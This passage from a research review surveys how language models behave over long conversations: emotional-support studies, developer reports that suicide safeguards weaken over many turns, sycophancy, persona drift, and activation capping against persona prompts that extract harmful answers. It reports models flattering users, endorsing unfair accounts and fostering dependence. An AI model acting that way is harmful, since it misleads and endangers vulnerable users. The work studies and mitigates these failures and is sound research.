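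The balance of questions and reflections varied widely between models. Claude had nearly four questions for every reflection, while GPT-4.1 had nearly twice as many reflections as questions. In five of Mistral Medium's seven conversations, the judge recorded no questions. But the judge could give each reply only one code, so a reply with a reflection followed by a question counted as only one of the two.

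Fonseca and colleagues expected to find models rushing past emotion, but the judge marked no cases in 28 conversations. Together, the counts suggest that the models acknowledged the feeling first and then moved on to solutions too soon. The acknowledgement may have been minimal, because one sentence of sympathy could be enough to avoid the mark. The judge did mark Mistral Medium for generic claims to understand the caregiver, an average of 2.71 times per conversation.

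It's also unclear whether the early advice did any harm. The judge estimated each caregiver's stress and mood from the first two and last two messages. Stress fell with all four models, and the models didn't differ reliably on any of the emotional measures. With seven conversations per model and no repeats, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Language models wrote both sides of each conversation, so a caregiver who seems calmer may only be echoing the other model's tone.

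GPT-5.4 was the only judge for these counts, and no clinician checked them. The word counts don't depend on its judgement, though. Mistral Medium's total is far enough from the others that a fair amount of error wouldn't close the gap, but the order of the other three could easily change.

### Clinicians rate the repairs

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, did bring in human experts. A rupture is a moment when the relationship between a helper and the person seeking help becomes strained, often because the person withdraws or objects. Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short dialogues between a person and a chatbot, based on a manual for rating ruptures in psychotherapy. In one, a woman describes a fight with her sister but laughs it off and adds smiley emojis. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking each named the type of rupture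 and wrote the chatbot's next reply. Then 22 mental-health clinicians and trainees each named the ruptures in seven dialogues and rated the models' repairs.

The models were nearly perfect at naming. All three chose the manual's broad category every time, while the experts did so in 73% of their answers. This is weak evidence of clinical skill, because the prompt gave the models the manual's definitions and the researchers had built the dialogues to fit them. The experts paid more attention to what was missing, such as tone of voice or how the person usually talks, and several saw more than one plausible label.

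The repairs did much worse, averaging 2.99 out of 5 across 462 ratings, with no reliable overall difference between the models. The experts' most common complaint was premature problem-solving, where the reply acknowledged the rupture and then offered a solution without engaging with the person's feelings. One expert explained that shifting too fast leaves no opportunity to name what the person is going through. The experts, who had clinical training, were describing a pattern close to the one in the dementia conversations.

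The experts usually described their own approach as a sequence in which they validate the person's reaction, ask an open question, explain the reasoning behind a suggestion, and adjust to the answer. The models had to pick one strategy from a list of ten and write one reply, so they had no chance to show patience over several turns. Some experts thought the replies were decent first steps. Nobody rated human-written repairs on the same scale, so the 2.99 rating has no human benchmark. Still, a model can end a single reply with a question instead of a solution, and the complaint was that the models too often chose the solution.

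### One story, told at once or in pieces

A model can also make the opposite mistake of comforting someone who needs instructions. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) covers how the mix of support changes as a person's story comes out. The researchers split 472 posts from five Reddit communities into fragments, keeping the original wording, and sent them one at a time to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Another model labeled each reply with up to three types of support, such as advice, teaching, empathy, validation or compliment.

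In one post, a 16-year-old boy writes that his girlfriend is pregnant. When Llama receives the whole post as one message, its reply looks balanced. It acknowledges that he is overwhelmed, credits him for taking responsibility, and suggests that he talk to his partner and a trusted adult, take parenting courses, and plan his finances. The reply's labels are advice, empathy and encouragement.

When he tells the same story over four messages, the model first reassures him. After he mentions the pregnancy, it asks how the couple will manage school, work and parenting. In the third message he says that he wants to be a good husband and father, and the model praises him. In the fourth he says he has no idea what to do, what to buy or where to find parenting courses. The model replies with a list of suggestions, the first of which is to stay calm and focused, and ends by telling him that he is "going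 to be an amazing dad".

The labels alone barely distinguish these two versions, because the fourth reply also counts as advice and encouragement. The sequence shows how each reply fits the message before it. Star and colleagues note that the praise builds up just as the boy's requests become more concrete. In the published extract, the model also discusses how to raise the child before the boy has said that he wants to. That mistake can't occur in the single-message version, because he has already stated his wishes when the model replies.

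Star and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to estimate how much distress the model registered in the user. Across the full set of posts, the firmest finding is that Llama and OLMo offered teaching (facts, skills and explanations) less often when this estimate was higher. Llama did so in 35.8% of replies when the estimate was "none" and in 8.3% when it was moderate or higher. Validation rose with distress in Llama but not in OLMo, and human annotators often disagreed about what counted as validation.

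The crisis literature recommends teaching a more distressed person less, at least early on. Teaching less becomes a fault when the person has asked to be taught, and the labels don't record whether that happened. The user's messages in the simulation are also fixed, so the boy can't complain that his question went unanswered. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### When people want advice at once

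The boy asked for advice in his first message. Many people in distress who write to a chatbot want practical help straight away, and a model that has learned to hold back may seem evasive to them. Patience can also turn into agreement, because a model that offers only sympathy tends to accept the person's version of events, including the parts that are unfair or untrue.

The experts in the rupture study were split on whether agreeing with the client helps. One thought it does, because people need validation after a rupture. Others objected that agreement leaves the client's thinking unchallenged and solves nothing. Several said that a helper can begin with agreement but has to introduce some challenge later.

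Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, provide a partial test. They collected 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice, leaving out any post that used words like "venting" or "advice". GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models rated the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. Soothing means comforting and calming the person. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation, or gently disagreeing. Endorsement means agreeing with the person's account of what caused the trouble or who behaved badly.

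Venting posts drew more soothing from the model than advice-seeking posts did, by 0.58 standard deviations. The model responded differently to the two kinds of post without being given labels, which counts against a fixed rule such as listening for five turns before suggesting anything. But the worry about agreement has some basis, because venting also drew more endorsement, by 0.31 standard deviations, and still by 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for the topic, length and emotional tone of the posts.

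A model can comfort people without siding with them. Compared with no assigned role, instructing a model to act as a therapist increased soothing and slightly reduced endorsement, while instructing it to act as a friend increased both. These effects were modest.

Ordinary readers may not notice the difference. Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults to rate a sample of the replies. By majority vote, the adults identified only 18 of 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the three roles about equally helpful, which is a problem for any training reward built on such ratings. However, endorsement is hard to judge even with clinical training, as the two trained raters agreed only moderately.

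The study doesn't settle the other half of the objection. It covers only first replies, so it can't show whether patience turns into evasion by the fifth reply. None of the nine behaviours is practical advice, so it also can't show whether people who wanted advice got it. A direct question is good evidence that someone is ready for an answer, and withholding that answer would misapply the crisis guidance. The guidance fits best when a person describes something painful and hasn't yet asked for anything.

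### Scoring a course of feeling

The measures so far describe what the model does, while *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scores how the user's mood changes over a long conversation. GPT-4o plays a person in a difficult situation and talks to the tested model for 40 turns. In some conversations, the simulated user gets bad news partway through. For example, someone who regrets past choices might hear about more successful relatives at a family gathering. The tested model isn't told about the event and has to infer it from what the user writes next.

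A second program rates the user's feeling after each turn, from very negative to very positive. If $s_t$ is the rating after turn $t$ and there are $T$ turns, the first measure is the average:

$$\text{BEL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

Tan and colleagues call this average the baseline emotional level, but it ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose one person's ratings go 1, 2, 3, 4 and another's go 4, 3, 2, 1. Both average 2.5, although the first person is recovering and the second is getting worse.

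The second measure catches this by looking at steps. Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the possible levels of feeling from lowest to highest, and let $m_{i,j}$ be how often a person at level $e_i$ is at level $e_j$ one turn later. Emotional trajectory volatility is then

$$\text{ETV} = \sum_{i<j} \omega(e_i)\,(e_j - e_i)\,(m_{i,j} - m_{j,i})$$

Upward steps add to the total and downward steps subtract from it. Bigger steps count for more, and the weight $\omega(e_i)$ increases the score for lifting someone from a low point. With all weights set to 1, the recovering person scores +3 and the declining one −3. A high score is good, even though "volatility" suggests instability. A third measure, the emotional centroid position, compares the average feeling before a step with the average feeling after it.

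Tan and colleagues tested 18 models. In English, the average level ranged from 33.9 out of 100 for Mistral-3.2-24B to 49.0 for Kimi-K2. Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, a model built for role-play, scored 34.9, well below the 47.2 of its general-purpose relative, Doubao-Seed-1.6. The models brought users back to a neutral mood fairly quickly when there was no bad news. Repeated bad news slowed the recovery, but less with the stronger models.

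The rating program works reasonably well on a simple positive-or-negative choice, matching human labels about 90% of the time in English and 75% in Chinese. It is less clear that a better mood is the right goal. Someone whose mother has just received a dementia diagnosis has good reason to be sad, and a helper who stays with them may not cheer them up within 40 turns, while a model that flatters or agrees with them might. In this test, diverting the user's attention lifted mood fastest, and Fonseca and colleagues would count some diversions as rushing past emotion. The simulated user is also a weakness, especially since ChatGPT-4o, which is closely related to the model playing the user, came second in English.

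There is some similar evidence from real users. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that people who discuss emotional issues with Claude tend to become more positive as the conversation goes on. This is encouraging, but the same doubt applies, because people also feel good when the model agrees with them. Mood scores are therefore most useful alongside a measure of what the model did to produce them.

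### What the developers report about long conversations

A model that behaves well at first and badly later is a serious danger to people at risk of suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many more messages. The post doesn't say how often this happened, or after how many messages.

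Two months later, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimating that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. But what counts as reliable depends on the grader. Clinicians in OpenAI's mental-health reviews agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

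OpenAI's more recent tests focus on danger that builds gradually, since an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier hints of self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes similar tests in which typically no single message reveals the danger, and reports significant further gains. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research group, also found that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk.

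In December 2025, Anthropic published more detailed figures showing the percentage of appropriate responses in three kinds of test on suicide and self-harm. In the first, the model answers a single message that shows clear risk. In the second, it holds a conversation of several turns, and graders check, for example, whether it asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. In the third, it takes over a real conversation from an older Claude model, which had sometimes responded badly.

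| Model | Single message | Several turns | Taking over an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The models score almost the same in the first column. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by less than two points on single messages but by 30 points over several turns, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed most of the improvement. The drop from the first column to the second can't be attributed to length alone, because the longer test also requires more of the model. That test comes closer to measuring sustained presence than most safety tests do, since a model can't pass just by giving a hotline number and ending the conversation.

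Anthropic explains that in the third test, the model tries to stay consistent with the earlier replies it is given, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5 changed direction well when the subject was self-harm. It did far worse in a similar test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), correcting course only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

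Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that users could find this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Yet when an auditor model held new conversations with them, each lasting dozens of exchanges, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 had. The newer models were much better at avoiding flattery in a new conversation than at stopping it once an earlier model had begun.

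## Changes of tone and persona in long conversations

In Anthropic's takeover test, models continuing an existing conversation fell into flattery, which they mostly avoided in a new conversation. A conversation can also shift a model's manner, which is called persona drift. This is hard to measure because any question about the model's manner becomes part of the conversation and may change what follows. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation.

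### Asking a question on a copy

Their material is 57 long sessions, most of them programming work, that 29 people donated from Claude Code and Codex CLI. In these programs, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code, often for hours. The test has four steps:

1. Cut a recorded session at a chosen point and copy the conversation up to there.
2. On the copy, tell the model to set the coding aside, and ask something unrelated, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"
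3. Ask the same question after filler, which is meaningless text with the same length and the same pattern of turns.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each reply from 0 to 3 without knowing which history came before it.

A reply scores 3 if it sounds like the usual careful assistant and 0 if it makes an unhedged personal claim. After filler text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no favourites "in the way humans do", but well into the coding session it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

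The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores. For a set of questions $\mathcal{P}$, with $\bar{J}_p$ as the mean score on question $p$,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \left(\bar{J}_p^{\,\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_p^{\,\text{session}}\right)$$

A positive gap means the real session made the model sound less like the usual assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83.

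For their main results, Ding and colleagues asked 23 models five questions about coding and the model itself at 12 points in a single session of 1,242 turns. Seventeen of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of long reasoning predicted which models would drift. Questions with fixed answers, such as 7 times 8, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested, so the session hadn't simply made the models worse at answering.

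A more personal reply isn't necessarily worse. If a stable register changes only for a reason, hours of shared work might be reason enough. But some of the changes would annoy a programmer. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single shell command and nothing else, Claude Opus 4.1 typically wrote almost eight times as much after the real session as after filler. The same model had no drift gap on the five questions, so a change in manner can show up on one measure and not on another.

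### Early drift, and how much to trust it

The change usually came early in the session, rather than building up slowly as the word "drift" suggests. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one message, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five messages and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards.

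Shortening the history didn't reliably help either. When a session grows too long, the coding program replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average.

Both results make sense if models respond to the kind of text in their context. Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the register about as much as the real history did. A summary of coding work is still text about coding work, so there's no reason to expect it to reset the tone.

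The comparison with filler also leaves out the effect of the filler itself. For the 57 sessions, the gap was 0.20 against meaningless text but 0.68 against a chat with no history. The difference of 0.48 suggests that a long stretch of meaningless text also changes a model's manner, and by more than the further 0.20 that real content adds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant's side of the session that all 23 models continued. Nineteen of those models came from other developers, so the test measures how they continue a conversation in which another developer's model wrote the earlier replies. The gap might be larger or smaller if they had written those replies themselves.

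The size of the effect also depends on which model judges it. On a sample of 190 replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 gave the same score 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. This disagreement matters most when gaps are small. Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the 57-session study, had an average gap of +0.17 according to one judge and −0.12 according to another, so it's unclear whether it drifted at all. Qwen3-32B, an open model, had a gap of 0.47 and drifted in every session.

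Newer models aren't consistently steadier. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested three more on ten sessions each. GPT-6 hardly moved (+0.01), Claude Fable 5.1 moved a little (+0.16), and Claude Opus 5 moved more than any model before it (+1.20).

### A reminder that does more than restore

To reverse the drift, Ding and colleagues insert an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, then asks for a one-line shell command and shows an example. The scores for the four Claude models show how strong the effect is.

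| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

"Restore" understates the reminder's effect. Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted, yet the reminder tripled its score, and Sonnet 4.5 ended up at twice its score after filler. The reminder also nearly gives the model the answers, since it includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences shortly before someone asks what kind of code it finds most beautiful.

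To find out how much of the effect comes from the wording, Ding and colleagues tested placebos, which are exchanges of the same shape with unrelated requests. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 with no insertion, 1.90, 2.00 and 2.16 with placebos about note headings, unit conversions and numbered lists, and 2.91 with the real reminder. So an unrelated businesslike exchange had between a quarter and a half of the reminder's effect.

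The reminder's wording did almost nothing to help the model follow strict output formats. The model met the format 82% of the time without help, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the unit-conversion placebo. Any short, disciplined exchange seems to reset the model's habits to some extent, and the reminder's wording then guides how the model talks about itself.

### Sliding back to the default

In the coding sessions, models drifted away from their usual manner. When a model has been instructed to behave unusually, it can drift back toward it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested three models with a sarcastic persona, a cold and machine-like persona, and no persona. In each condition, each model answered the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. A judge rated the 90,000 replies on 7-point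 scales, such as how empathic or how inappropriate they were.

The instructions worked at first. To see whether they kept working, Reani and colleagues compared each reply with the reply the same model gave to the same message without a persona. If $Y$ is a rating, the distance from the default is

$$D = |Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{default}}|$$

For sarcasm they averaged this over harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness, and for coldness over empathy and human-likeness.

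| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. Coldness faded in all three models, but less. Both personas faded about twice as fast in medicine, finance and mental health as in entertainment. A model has a reason to soften when someone describes an illness, but a user who chose a cold assistant might not want it to.

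Some of the trend could come from the method. The scripted users never react to insults, but real people would. The judge saw example ratings matched to early, middle or late turns, which could create differences between those stages. The models also worked with a sliding window, which drops old messages from a long conversation. If it dropped the persona instructions, that could explain a return to the default. Gemini's steady sarcasm makes this less likely, although Gemini could have been copying its own recent replies.

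The two kinds of drift need opposite remedies. Training that keeps a model closer to its default manner should help with the coding sessions, but it would probably make a requested persona fade faster. Developers therefore need to decide which manner a model should keep, because a general instruction to be consistent doesn't specify one.

### A direction inside the model

All these scores come from a judge reading the replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead look for the default persona in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

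First they asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to every role. They removed replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. They computed a default vector in the same way from the model's answers as itself. The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the role vectors, so it points from "playing a character" towards "being the usual assistant". It lies close to the direction in which the role vectors differ most from one another, so the contrast isn't just an artifact of the subtraction.

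Pushing the activations along this axis changed behaviour as expected. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen, but after a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' position on the axis during conversations with simulated users, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

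The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the gradual decline in the therapy conversations may partly have happened because users' messages became more personal over time.

This also helps explain why coding looks safe here but risky in Ding and colleagues' work. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. The two measures may also capture different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end, its replies to their questions scored slightly lower, not higher. But they pushed at only one layer of the network, and Lu and colleagues found that their own method needed several.

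That method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If $h$ is the activation vector at some layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the minimum, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position on the axis. If it is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to raise it to 5, but it leaves positions above 5 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the position of a typical default reply and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

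They tested capping on prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four ability tests, including one of emotional intelligence. It also helped in individual conversations. In one, an uncapped Qwen told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever", while the capped version stayed supportive and suggested contact with other people.

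Moving away from the assistant end isn't harmful in itself. Qwen was about equally far from it when playing an angel and a demon, but gave more harmful answers as the demon. A good listener may also need to sound different from a good debugger, so a low position in a therapy conversation could reflect either suitable warmth or a problem. Capping treats both cases the same way. The three models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

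### When models talk to each other

When two models talk to each other, their tendencies may have more room to grow than in a conversation with a person, who interrupts, gets bored and changes the subject. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. If every reply amplified a tendency by 10%, it would be almost seven times as strong after 20 replies.

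Ko and Geiping looked for such recurring states, which they call attractors, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Copies of the same model started from similar openings, then moved towards a manner typical of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 stayed combative. Models also developed distinct manners when nobody assigned them a side, and repeated runs ended similarly.

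The study's numerical score for how separate these end states are is weaker evidence. Ko and Geiping turn each final reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then take the average squared distance $d^2$ from model A's final replies to those of the nearest other model, B, and divide it by the spread of A's own replies. They treat any result above 1 as separation. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the two averages, then

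$$\frac{d^2}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

This score can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The differences in measurable traits are more convincing. On a scale from 0 to 1, Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation, and the next model scored 0.12.

Traits also spread from one model to another. Models that debated Haiku commented on the conversation more than when they debated copies of themselves, while GPT-4o mini and some others made their partners more flattering. On average, two different models ended 24% closer together than they would have if each had talked to a copy of itself. In tests with simulated users, part of what looks like a model's own drift may therefore come from the model playing the user.

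### What causes the drift

Kenneth Li and colleagues offered an early explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds, as Ko and Geiping report. They attributed the drift to fading attention, meaning that the model gives less weight to its opening instructions as the conversation gets longer.

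This roughly fits the fading personas. But all the scripts had the same number of messages, so fading attention alone doesn't explain why the personas faded faster in medicine than in entertainment, or why Gemini stayed sarcastic. It explains even less about the coding sessions, where the models lost a manner that came from training, not from an opening instruction, and often lost it within a few messages.

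Imitation explains the coding sessions better. A model that continues a text tends to continue its style too. The debates are the cleanest evidence because Ko and Geiping changed only the partner, and the model's manner changed too. Yet imitation should also have kept the sarcastic personas going, since each reply followed a long run of sarcastic ones. In two of the three models the personas didn't last, so something else, most likely training, must have counteracted the imitation.

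Imitation also depends on who seems to be speaking. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a person seeking help and another respond. (Guy Laban is not the Laban who led the sharded tests.) Normally both models received the same labelled transcript, so the labels didn't always match a model's own side of the conversation. In the other condition, the words were the same, but each model saw its own messages marked as "self" and the rest as "partner". Human annotators found echoing, where a model takes over its partner's role, in 9% to 82% of conversations with the original labels, depending on the models, and in none with the new labels. Persona drift also fell on most measures, but only modestly. Confused labels therefore explain the echoing and a small part of the drift. The labels in an ordinary chat are already right, so changing them would help little there.

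A third explanation is that developers never fully specify the assistant. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that the assistant is a thinly written fictional character, and that the model fills in the rest from patterns it has learned. If so, drift should be worst where the character description is least detailed. Some of Ding and colleagues' results fit this well. Among six models that drifted, the gap was only 0.09 on questions such as "What is your name?" but 0.63 on questions such as "Are we friends?". Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. But none of these studies varied how fully a persona was specified, and the theory is vague enough to fit many other results.

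Training without long dialogues could easily contribute too, since a model that has rarely practised keeping the same manner for 50 turns may be bad at it. The early drift doesn't rule this out, because a model trained only on isolated requests would lack practice even at the second turn. Models also differed greatly on the same coding session, so something about how developers build them must matter. But as with the original sharded tests, nobody changed the training data while holding the rest fixed. A direct test would train one model twice, with and without long dialogues, and ask both versions the same questions on the same copied sessions.

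## What isolated training examples leave out

Researchers have run small versions of that test. They add some conversations to a partly trained model's training data and compare the result with a model trained without them. Interpreting the results requires knowing which words in an example the model learns from.

### One example, token by token

Take an example in which someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper and the assistant explains. The chat template turns the exchange into one text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software checks how much went to the token that actually follows. The total error is

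$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest, including the user's words. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the error, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the total.

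*TrajLong* (2026), a study of training on long records of agents' work, also masks system messages and tool results. The model still reads the masked text as context, and it learns to write the assistant's reasoning, tool calls (commands to other software) and replies. Training recipes usually also train the model to produce the marker that ends the reply, which teaches it when to stop.

The person with the stained jumper might write back that it is cashmere, or that they have already tried hot water. A good second reply would withdraw any advice that no longer applies and keep the same manner. Li and colleagues' survey describes a benchmark, MT-Eval, that sorts later messages into four kinds, none of which can occur in a single-turn example: following up on a reply, refining a request, expanding on a topic, and recalling something from earlier.

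Single-turn examples can partly teach a model to leave something open. If the reply in an example is a question, such as whether the stain is still wet, the model can learn to ask. But the example ends before the person answers, so the model never practises using the answer. Whoever writes the reply also knows there won't be a second one, so they have good reason to include everything. If most examples are written this way, the end marker nearly always follows a complete answer, and the model could easily learn completion bias. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments below don't measure it directly.

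A model fine-tuned only on single turns may still be able to sustain a whole conversation, because its pretraining text includes a great deal of conversation, such as interviews, forum threads and dialogue from novels.

### Training every reply or only the last

Now suppose the example is a recorded conversation with replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $h_k$ be everything before reply $k$. Developers can train all the replies or only the last one:

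$$L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(y_k \mid h_k), \qquad L_{\text{last}} = -\log p(y_N \mid h_N)$$

The first version contains the same terms as unrolling the conversation into $N$ separate examples, because the model predicts each reply only from the text before it. It also takes less compute. If each of five turns takes 200 tokens, one pass covers 1,000 tokens, while the unrolled examples total 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 = 3,000.

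Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe training two versions of a programming model from the software company JetBrains. One version answers directly and learned from every assistant reply. The other writes out its reasoning first and learned only from the final reply and the reasoning behind it. To get more out of each conversation, they made up to five training samples from it, each with a different reply as the target.

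A likely reason for the difference is that chat templates often delete old reasoning. For example, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the template for NVIDIA's model drops the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives. A single training text can't reproduce this, because the reasoning behind the first reply has to be present when the model learns to write that reply and absent when it learns to write the second. Using separate samples solves the problem but adds more text to process.

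A model trained on every reply also imitates the bad ones. *ReSURE* (2025) argues that the quality of training replies varies with their depth in the conversation, and that early replies are usually short and easier to learn. The method therefore tracks the typical error at each depth and uses it to set each sample's weight.

Last-turn training, which uses only the final reply in each conversation, keeps a model from imitating weak early replies. But people often stop writing because they have what they need, so the model would see many successful endings and few replies from the middle of a conversation, where patience matters most. Unrolling the conversation, so that each reply becomes a training example, corrects this imbalance.

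### How much conversation the datasets contain

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixing It in Post* that most of the post-training data behind leading models is inaccessible, even when the models are open. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many long dialogues ChatGPT or Claude was trained on, and the available figures come from projects that share more of their data.

Djuhera and colleagues analysed two large fine-tuning sets. Tülu 3 is 95% single-turn and has almost no multi-turn mathematics. SmolTalk, which its developers designed for small chat models, is 70% multi-turn, although many of its conversations have only three turns.

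*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their fine-tuning set, part of a collection called Dolci, has no component dedicated to multi-turn chat, though some components contain conversations. For example, about 85,000 of the 200,000 simulated tool-use records (42.3%) have more than one user message. The preference data does have a dedicated multi-turn part, with 10,000 prompts, but the two replies in each pair differ only in the last turn, so it trains the model only on that turn.

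Among newer sets, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports about 700,000 synthetic dialogues alongside roughly 10 million other chat samples.

| Dataset | Size | Known multi-turn part |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 0.94 million | about 5% |
| SmolTalk, fine-tuning | 1.1 million | 70% |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.15 million | at least 4% |
| Olmo 3, preference tuning | 0.26 million | about 4% |
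| Nemotron-Cascade 2, general chat | about 10.6 million | at least 7% |

The figures marked "at least" could be too low, since other parts of those sets may include conversations that nobody counted separately.

Much of the newer multi-turn data is about completing tasks with tools. Nemotron-Cascade 2 adds 822,000 conversational tool-use samples, and the *TrajLong* mixture, from October 2026, includes 278,880 customer-service conversations. A model could learn from such data to keep track of a booking, but it would learn much less about how to keep supporting someone who is upset.

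*StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a voice model on multi-turn dialogues from natural spoken interaction, with less weight on replies in a written style, to keep its replies in a spoken register. The model scored 10 points above its nearest rival when people rated it in live use. But the report doesn't compare it with a version trained without this data selection, so how much the selection contributed to the score is unknown.

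### Why long conversations are scarce

Most recorded conversations with chatbots are short. *ShareChat* (2025) presents 142,808 conversations from five platforms, with an average of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. The median is 1 in four earlier datasets, including two large collections of real chats. Conversations that people choose to share may be longer than usual.

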